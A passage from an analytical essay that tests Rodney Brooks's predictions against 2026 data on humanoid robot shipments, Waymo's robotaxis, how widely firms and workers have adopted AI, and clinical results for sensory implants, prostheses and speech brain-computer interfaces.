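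Humanoids are a better test because their makers sell them as machines that could do many jobs. MERICS reports that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world's total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, or about 43 for every humanoid.

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, summarizing the firm's next count in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), reported more than 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far. Counterpoint had forecast over 50,000 for the whole of 2026, which the industry can now reach even if it ships 25% fewer in the fourth quarter than in the third.

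The exact number of humanoid robots shipped is unknown, and estimates for the same half-year differ by a factor of about two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from a rival firm, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report over 40,000 from another Chinese industry body. Definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, Counterpoint's humanoid makers include Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels.

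If sales are doubling every year, an error of a factor of two moves any forecast by only one year.

### What the humanoids do

Counterpoint divides the first half's shipments by use. The numbers of robots below apply its percentages to a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
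| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |
| Everything else | under 3% | under 700 |

The number of these robots that do paid work depends on what counts as work. A robot can be rented to dance at a company party, but it mostly repeats programmed movements. About 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Adding service robots raises the total to about 8,000. That is probably too high a count of robots doing paid work, since Counterpoint notes that unstaffed pharmacies and similar shops are also places where robots collect training data.

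MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, one of the leading Chinese makers, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, 4,000 of them do the work of about 2,000 people on the same shift.

Companies buy data-production robots to record people operating them, then use the recordings to train other robots. In Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, data production accounts for 22% of the industry's revenue in 2025, more than manufacturing at 17%. The data-production revenue comes from buyers who are still trying to make robots useful. That may be a normal early stage, since somebody has to collect the data, but sales could fall sharply if investors lost patience before the robots improved.

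Some signs point to a shift towards real jobs. Counterpoint says the combined share of entertainment, data and research uses fell slightly in the first half of the year, and expects service and industrial uses to overtake them within five years. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the third quarter's growth.

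The makers' market shares also suggest demand from factories. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. Its 19.8% share of third-quarter shipments comes to about 3,200. The market leader, AgiBot, shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly below its average for the previous two quarters. Many of AgiBot's smaller robots go to China's rental market for performances, so the makers that gained share probably did not rely on that market.

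### NEO and the case for homes

The best-known humanoid for the home is 1X's NEO. When it launched, Evans (2025) described it in *2 November 2025* as a $20,000 robot that could walk but needed a remote operator for everything else, including folding laundry. 1X hoped to use recordings of the operators to train an AI that would eventually replace them. Evans calls this an extreme case of a familiar catch-22, in which a company needs users to get data but needs data to build something worth using.

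The operator also adds to the cost. The robot's $20,000 price comes to about $11 a day over five years. If the robot does two hours of chores a day and the operator costs $15 an hour, the labor costs $30 a day, nearly three times as much as the machine. Either the household or 1X's investors have to pay for that labor. Teleoperated robots also don't count towards claim 2, however many 1X sells.

1X has probably sold few humanoids so far. It was not among the five largest makers in either of Counterpoint's counts for 2026. The fifth-largest maker shipped 650 humanoids in the first half and about 800 in the third quarter, so unless Counterpoint missed some, 1X delivered fewer than 1,500 by the end of September.

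TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) implies an even lower maximum for 1X's shipments. A 3% share for the rest of the world is roughly 600 to 1,200 robots in the first half, depending on whose total is right, and that includes robots from Figure, Tesla, Agility and every other maker outside China as well as 1X.

Counterpoint's table has no row for households. Some families may have bought a small Unitree robot for fun, and Counterpoint might count those under entertainment. UBTech has also started a home brand for companionship, education and entertainment, with no mention of housework.

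The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), whose headline continues "sooner than you think", is more optimistic. Many companies plan to start in factories and warehouses, where the surroundings are more predictable, but the article suggests that homes may come first. One decent reason is that a slow robot is less of a problem at home than on an assembly line, where it holds up everyone after it.

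Wear may be another. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, says that the company Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million bends. A joint that bends once a second through two eight-hour shifts a day would reach that number in just under a year. With two hours of chores a day, the same joint would last more than seven years, so a part that wears out too soon for factory work could still be good enough for a home.

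That argument eases concerns about cost and durability, but success rates in Figure's trials were still too low for unsupervised work. According to Life.ru's summary, about 60% of humanoids are still used for data collection, research and entertainment, so the original article evidently gave a less optimistic picture of humanoids today than the briefing's headline gave of their future.

### Warehouses

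GXO, an American company that runs warehouses for other businesses, has one of the largest announced plans for humanoids. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement with the robot maker Apptronik, whose Apollo robots would pick goods, move boxes, pack and sort. The two companies started working together in 2024. They plan to hold further trials from 2027, put the first robots into regular use in North America late that year, and deploy up to 1,000 over four years.

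The agreement covers up to 1,000 robots, and each task has to meet productivity and safety targets before the companies go further. GXO is therefore committed to testing the robots but free to stop. The full 1,000 would average 250 a year, about half a percent of this year's worldwide shipments. GXO will rent the robots as a service, so Apptronik bears much of the risk if they perform poorly.

Other American plans begin in 2027. For that year, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a deal to put Agility's Digit robots in a Kansas farm-equipment factory, as well as shipments of Tesla's Optimus. Agility went public in November 2026, and Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects its quarterly reports to show how much demand there is for the robots and how they compare with human workers. Its first disclosures show that the latest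 robots charge faster and run longer, but that their high cost is an obstacle. Black points out that in videos of robots, someone with a remote control is often standing out of view, so regular company reports would be much better evidence.

### Waymo

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a robot entering public life. Stanley, the car that Brooks praised in 2007, finished its desert race in 2005. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Going from an empty desert course to paying passengers in one metropolitan area took 15 years, with some of the world's best-funded engineers working on the single skill of driving.

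Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that a "self-driving car" once meant a family car that could take its owner anywhere. The term now refers to taxi fleets that companies own, maintain and watch over. A car operated by Cruise, an early leader, dragged a pedestrian underneath it after another vehicle had hit her. General Motors, which owned Cruise, suspended its operations in late 2023 and closed the business a year later. Brooks now thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter in the United States, with Zoox far behind.

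Waymo provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune story from November 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

Waymo did the analysis itself and had to choose which human drivers were comparable, but even a fair amount of bias wouldn't explain a gap that large. Deaths are harder to judge. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected over that distance with ordinary drivers, and the difference between one death and three could easily be luck.

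People still help driverless cars. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked busy intersections until Waymo paused the service.

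Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally sends one request for help per hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. Seventeen people can handle that. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200. Human drivers make mistakes too, but a power cut doesn't leave them all waiting for the same few advisers.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks describes the confirmation request as a leftover debugging feature and notes that Waymo appears to be solving the problem by removing it. He also describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 to fix small problems, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open, which the car can't do itself.

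Unlike the early NEO, which people controlled remotely, a Waymo drives itself, and the helpers answer questions when it gets stuck. Brooks considers the rate of these interventions the most important number in the business because it determines whether a fleet can make money.

Freeways caused the most trouble in 2026. According to the same Fortune story, several Waymos entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city rides. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

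Waymo fits Brooks's picture better than any humanoid does. Its cars have become part of daily life in several cities over many years, and regulators have been able to restrict one use of them without stopping the rest. But the cars have only become better at driving, just as robot vacuums have only become better at vacuuming. A more general intelligence would help the cars handle unusual situations such as construction sites and power cuts.

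### How long until robots are common at home?

About 130 million households live in the United States, so 10% of them is 13 million. Suppose companies sell 50,000 humanoids in the first year and that sales then grow by a fixed fraction g each year. After n years the total is

50,000 × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

The main difficulty is choosing g, the annual growth rate. For comparison, Brooks uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates that this is 38% growth a year, says he didn't foresee it, and calls it a very high rate to sustain for any complex technology. At the optimistic end, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that annual humanoid shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year and pass 510,000 by 2030.

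The table shows how long it would take to put humanoids in 13 million American homes if every humanoid in the world went to a different home there, and if only one in ten did.

| Annual growth in sales | Basis for the rate | Every humanoid goes to a US home | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | iRobot's running total since 2007 | 23 years | 37 years |
| 38% | Falcon 9 | 14 years | 21 years |
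| 95% | IDC's forecast, continued past 2030 | 8 years | 12 years |
| 100% | Sales double every year | 8 years | 11 years |

The first column of results is far too generous, since nearly all of today's humanoids come from Chinese makers and hardly any do housework. The growth rate matters far more than the starting number, though, and cutting that number by 90% adds only three years if sales double annually. Accounting for robots that wear out also makes little difference. If each lasts five years, the 14 years at 38% growth become 15.

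Falcon 9's 38% is also slightly generous here, because it is the growth rate of the running total of launches, and the table applies it to yearly sales. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* suggests a running total of about 66,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If that total grew by 38% a year, it would take about 16 years to reach 13 million. However, humanoid sales have recently grown much faster than 38% a year. Sales of new products often grow quickly while they are small, and it is unclear how long this can last. If sales doubled every year, they would rise from 50,000 in the first year to 6.4 million in the eighth.

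Factories could probably build that many. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid needs far less material than a car. Demand is more likely to be the limit, and it depends on reliability. If an update made robots dependable enough to leave unsupervised, sales might jump suddenly instead of growing at a fixed rate.

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Elon Musk said he was confident of making a million Optimus robots a year by 2030, about twice IDC's forecast for the whole world. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla among the makers that shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids that year. To reach a million a year by 2030, Tesla would have to increase its output about fivefold every year.

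GXO's plan covers nearly the same period but tops out at 1,000 robots. The difference may be partly because GXO would have to rely on the robots in its own warehouses.

If sales double every year from 50,000 in 2026, companies will have sold about 1.6 million humanoids by the end of 2030, enough to put one in 1.2% of American homes. If sales grow 38% a year instead, the total will be about 530,000, enough for 0.4%. General AI that arrived by then could still run on those robots, but almost nobody would have seen it develop gradually in a robot at home.

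## Data on how AI software spreads through society

AI software has already reached far more people than household robots are likely to reach by 2030. In early December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About one person in seven worldwide was therefore using ChatGPT each week. In February, OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users.

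Software is therefore a better test of claim 3 than robots are. The first half of the claim, that ordinary commercial and social forces spread AI, describes ChatGPT well, because people chose to use it and most pay nothing. The second half, that society adapts along the way, depends on how deeply people and firms use the software, which is hard to judge from user counts.

### Users, firms and hours

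Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* draws on repeated national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans in this age group used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it at work. But workers spent only 5.3% of all working hours using it.

These figures are compatible. Suppose an office has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week. If 40 of them use AI for five hours a week each, the office uses AI in 200 of its 4,000 weekly working hours, or 5%.

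| Measure (United States) | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 60.8% (August 2026) | about 40% (August 2024) |
| Workers who use it for work | 40.5% (August 2026) | 40.7% (November 2025) |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% (September–October 2026) | 17.3% (November 2025) |
| Share of work hours spent using it | 5.3% (August 2026) | 0.5–3.5% (2024) |

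The second row is surprising, because AI agents improved greatly between those two dates. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same series, 45.2% in May. The surveys average about 4,500 respondents each, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, though summer holidays may have contributed. One low reading doesn't establish a plateau, but workplace use has clearly not risen sharply as the software's abilities have.

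The benefits are also concentrated. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 55% of workers don't use AI for work even once a month. Another 9% say it saves them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounts for more than half of all hours saved.

The main official source on firms' use of AI is a U.S. Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The official series on AI use in production ends at about 10%, because only the older question measured it.

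The table's figures for firms come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and are based on the broader question. They rise by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by around the end of 2029.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the other two, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI in some form. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If only those firms used AI, adoption would be 0.9% measured by the share of firms, but 56% measured by the share of workers whose employer uses it.

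Allen considers this kind of difference the main reason for the gap, but later Census results suggest that it explains only a small part. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets 32%, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The rest probably comes more from who answers and how they understand the question. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a Census form, or may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

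*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses tracked by Ramp, which processes corporate spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) adds that Ramp's index leaves out free tools and doesn't measure how heavily a firm uses the products it buys.

AI appears to spread fastest when measured by number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot a single question counts as a user. The number of firms using AI gives an intermediate picture, since one department's use can make a whole company count as an adopter. AI appears to spread slowest when measured by hours of use, which rise only when many people change how they spend the day.

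Hours of use are becoming a less accurate measure of how much work AI does, though. A manager who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all day might reasonably report five minutes of use. By August, agents at OpenAI were already working about three days for every day of human work. If that pattern spreads to other employers, AI could do much more of the work while the share of human hours spent using it hardly changes.

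### AI and older technologies at the same age

The fairest measure available for all four technologies is the share of people or homes that used them at all.

| Technology | Counting from | Time since then | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | almost 2 years | about 40% of adults |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | almost 4 years | 61% of adults |
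| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 years | about 20% of adults |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 years | about 20% of adults |
| Electric light | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | 17 years | about 3% of homes |

On this measure, AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet did. At work, according to Harvard University's tracker, it reached roughly 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. The figures for AI, the internet and computers come from the economists behind the tracker, and the figure for electric light from the economic historian Paul David.

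AI could spread quickly largely because the older technologies it relies on were already in place. An early personal computer cost thousands of dollars, and an electric light needed a power station and wires into the house. People can use a chatbot on a phone or laptop they already own, over an existing connection, often for free. The table therefore shows that people can get AI quickly, but not that AI will change the economy as quickly.

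### Jobs and productivity

Most managers report that AI has changed little so far. In Census survey data that Tabarrok cites from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The split was almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

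Payroll and government records can reveal changes that managers don't notice or don't attribute to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then tracked employment by age group while accounting for anything that affected a whole firm. In the first version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

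For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but they found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than a percent or two.

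Both results could be right. The Danish study mainly compares people who already have jobs, so it is less suited to finding graduates whom nobody hired, and its records end earlier. A fall in employment among young workers can also be too small to notice in a firm's total employment. If the young workers in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% loss among them would cut total employment by only about a quarter of a percent, which few managers would report on a Census form.

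The timing makes it harder to attribute the American result to AI. Employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022, around ChatGPT's launch, but fewer than 4% of firms used AI in production in September 2023. Rising interest rates and a pullback after the pandemic hiring boom could have reduced junior technology jobs without AI. Accounting for firm-wide shocks doesn't fully rule this out, because a firm short of money may stop hiring juniors first. AI's involvement seems more likely the longer the decline lasts and the more it is concentrated in work that AI does alone.

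The productivity figures agree more closely. In the Harvard tracker, the time saved is 2.1% of all work hours. If workers turned all of that into extra output, productivity would be about 2% higher than without AI, or roughly half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's launch. The executives' forecast also comes to about half a point a year. Such a gain would be valuable, but productivity growth normally varies by more than that from year to year. Both numbers are uncertain because people aren't very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

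### The case that diffusion sets the pace

Brooks would expect widespread use with little economic effect at this stage. In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad predictions by confusing four processes:

- A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can take an idea from obscurity to the sides of buses within months.
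- A well-engineered product takes 20 years or more to reach mass use if it is software, and longer if it is hardware.
- A technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

Brooks accepts that copying a program costs nothing, but he thinks software still spreads slowly because firms wait to see how others get on with it, or don't want to change how they work. Programmers began developing Linux, a free operating system, in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

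Linux faced a harder task than chatbots because it had to replace systems that already did the same job, while chatbots had much less to replace. The 50-year figure is also debatable, since the web had transformed newspapers, music and shopping within about 20 years of reaching the public. A reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, which is true on the simplest measure. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake but gave no data.

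Brooks has a better case on the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops it much further. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built with them), adoption (a decision to use a product) and diffusion (spread through the economy). Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital works. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed society greatly.

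Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses the electric factory as the main analogy. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a single electric motor gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and habits, and about 40 years passed between the first industrial motors in the 1880s and the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same stage as the owners who only replaced the engine.

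Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more impressed by AI's abilities without giving up the argument. In 2025 they rejected a fast takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They criticize people who identify this bottleneck and stop there, without asking how drug testing could become faster and more efficient.

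Slow diffusion gives society time to adjust, and so supports claim 3, only if AI's abilities also grow slowly. In Brooks's 2008 scenario, society and AI develop together. If software takes 20 years to spread and a new generation of AI arrives every few months, most institutions will be adapting to models that are many generations old. So if Brooks's four time scales describe AI well, they count against the second half of his forecast, unless AI research slows down.

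### Three reasons diffusion might not hold AI back

Access to AI software can spread largely without new factories, as ChatGPT's growth shows, although the data centers behind it take years to build. Use by firms spreads less easily. TechInformed reports a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. If cheap copies were enough to cause rapid adoption, many more firms should have adopted AI sooner than they had planned.

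Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AI can help install itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's records, move the old data across and explain the new system to the staff. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents in organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

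The figure stayed at 22% in smaller organizations. Small firms have few technical staff, so they ought to gain the most from software that installs itself. Census figures show a similar gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant growth in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that by October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50 employees. AI is evidently removing some of the technical work of adoption, mainly for firms that already had people to do it. It can't yet decide who is liable for a mistake or persuade a department to give up its old procedure.

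The strongest reply to the diffusion argument is that AI can improve AI without spreading much beyond the companies that make it. Only a few thousand researchers need to change how they work, and they have strong reasons to. Agents at OpenAI work more hours than its researchers do, while the average American worker uses AI for about two hours a week. That gap could widen even if the diffusion argument is correct. AI companies need outside revenue to pay for computers, but large investments and revenue from ChatGPT's 100 million paying users can fund much research even if the average office changes slowly.

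Kapoor and colleagues answer this with evidence about ability. They had AI agents write research papers from start to finish, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is a reason to doubt that AI can take over open-ended research today. It would no longer apply if the next models wrote better papers, even if hospitals and law firms were still slow to adopt the old models.

### Using AI and adapting to it

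Surveys mostly measure the use of AI, such as drafting the same weekly report with a chatbot. They less often measure whether institutions adapt by changing a rule, a job or a routine because of AI, for instance by deciding that the report isn't needed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Some people in most kinds of job use AI, but in most of those jobs fewer than half the workers do, even when their work is nearly the same.

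AI's effects on jobs seem to come when firms adapt to it. The Census researchers found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they had put AI into more of their functions or had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between cuts and workers' own use of AI for tasks. This is only a correlation, and very few firms reported any cuts. But the pattern matches the history of factory electrification, where the big changes came when factories adopted new floor plans, and it suggests that today's small effects are a poor guide to what will happen if firms reorganize.

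Besides speeding up coding, AI tools have already changed how some organizations decide whether to buy software. For decades, the normal advice was to buy standard software and avoid the cost of maintaining your own. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The true share is probably lower, because McKinsey advises companies on AI and its respondents aren't a random sample.

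Rules are changing too, sometimes to restrict AI. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways while they continued to drive in cities. Restricting AI counts as adaptation just as permitting it does, because claim 3 requires only that institutions respond in time.

The Census Bureau broadened the AI question in its business survey in November 2025, because the old wording about goods and services missed much of what firms were doing with AI. It changed the wording again in October 2026, within weeks of an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains on the form that this used to be called AI. The new name did not make the survey better at tracking AI, as the 2025 change had.

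## Clinical evidence on implants and prostheses

Claim 4 is about what people have put inside their own bodies, which none of those surveys covers. The cochlear implants, retina chips and robotic legs that Brooks pointed to in 2000 have all improved since, and surgeons now also implant devices that turn brain signals into speech. But nearly everyone with one of these devices had lost an ability, and most got back only part of it.

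### Hearing, sight and walking

Cochlear implants are by far the most common of these devices. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands and sends the result through the skin to a receiver, which drives a row of about 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. Each electrode stimulates nerve fibers that normally respond to a particular range of pitches. Brooks counted thousands of users in 2000. The hearing scientist Fan-Gang Zeng marked the millionth implant in 2022, though there are fewer users than implants because some people have two.

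Most people who lose their hearing as adults can follow speech in a quiet room with an implant. Noise and music remain difficult because the implant's few electrodes replace about 3,500 sensory cells. The surgery can also destroy the ear's remaining natural hearing, so a person with normal hearing would end up hearing worse. Although a million implants are strong evidence that people accept electronics in their heads, they are not evidence that healthy people want them.

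Retina chips have taken longer. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the PRIMA chip in 38people, with an average age of 79, who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. The chip is 2 millimeters square and has 378 light-powered pixels. Surgeons slide it under the part of the retina where the light-sensing cells have died. Glasses with a camera capture the scene and project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into pulses that stimulate the surviving nerve cells.

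After a year, 26 of the 32 people available for testing could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. Without magnification, their vision through the chip averaged about 20/417, close to the limit set by the size of the pixels. Zooming in with the camera improved their vision, at best to 20/42, but let them see less of the page at once. Part of the improvement therefore came from the zoom, and the trial had no comparison group that used a camera and zoom without the chip. Holz and colleagues point out that other magnifying aids typically give about half the improvement.

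Half of the 38 people had at least one serious adverse event, most often raised pressure in the eye. Four of the 26 events were severe, including a detached retina. Most of the 26 happened within two months of surgery and cleared up. An elderly person who can no longer read might reasonably take that risk, but taking it would make no sense for someone with good eyes.

The manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), reports that the average gain had grown to 29 letters after three years, but only 18 of the original 38 people contributed to that result. If people who did badly were more likely to drop out, the average is too high.

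The PRIMA vision implant won approval in July 2026 for sale in 30 European countries. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will seek American approval through a special route for devices that treat small groups of patients. Science Corp planned dozens of commercial implants in 2026 and about 200 in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026).

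Prosthetic legs have come closest to normal. Hugh Herr, almost certainly the colleague who walks on prototype robot legs in Brooks's 2000 essay, now leads a group at MIT that combines a motorized prosthesis with a different kind of amputation. Muscles normally work in pairs. When one contracts, the other stretches, and the brain uses this to sense where the limb is. A standard amputation cuts the link between the muscles. Herr's surgical colleagues reconnect them within the remaining part of the leg, and electrodes on the skin pick up the muscles' signals to control the prosthetic ankle.

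*Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation* (Song, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared seven people who had this surgery with seven who had a standard amputation. The first group's top walking speed was 41% higher than the second group's and about the same as that of people with both legs. The surgery restored only about 18% of the normal nerve signals from the muscles, so even a small amount of feedback seems to improve walking substantially. The groups were small, though, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

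A motor could in principle be stronger than a calf muscle, so a prosthetic leg could surpass the natural one more easily than an eye or ear implant could. But a healthy person would have to give up a working leg to benefit.

### Speech and cursor control

Brain-computer interfaces started later. *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians, dates the first implant of the 96-electrode BrainGate array, in a patient with a spinal cord injury, to 2004. In the early trials, paralyzed people moved a cursor by trying to move a hand. Trials for speech came later, and the main ones involved people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Their brains still send the commands for speech, but their muscles no longer carry them out properly.

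A Stanford trial, published as *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), decoded one participant's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 23.8% of the words wrong, so a listener would often have to guess what the speaker meant.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, University of California, Davis, 2026) reports on a man who had 256 electrodes implanted in 2023. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. Language models then choose the most likely words. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home, with no researcher present for most of the study, and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. Before that, his best options were an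 expert interpreter at 6.8 words a minute and a head-controlled mouse at 6.3.

The latest version got 99.2% of words right when he repeated sentences that researchers gave him. The system was less accurate in everyday conversation, where it got 53% of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. Much of that conversation took place on earlier versions, while he mouthed words silently, a method that got 96.5% of words right in tests. His sentences averaged almost 11 words, so at 96.5% accuracy about 68% of them should have been perfect if errors were independent. Fatigue, longer sentences and his own strict marking may explain some of the gap.

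The result is still remarkable for him. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on the same man, explains that losing the ability to communicate often determines whether people with advanced ALS accept life-sustaining care. But the evidence comes from one person, whose implant is wired through his skin to a cart of computers that he cannot take out of the house.

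Companies are trying to get rid of the wires. Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk in 2016, places a coin-sized device in the skull, and a robot sews electrode threads into the brain. Its first user was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down and had previously operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* (2025) lists battery management and movement of the leads among the remaining problems.

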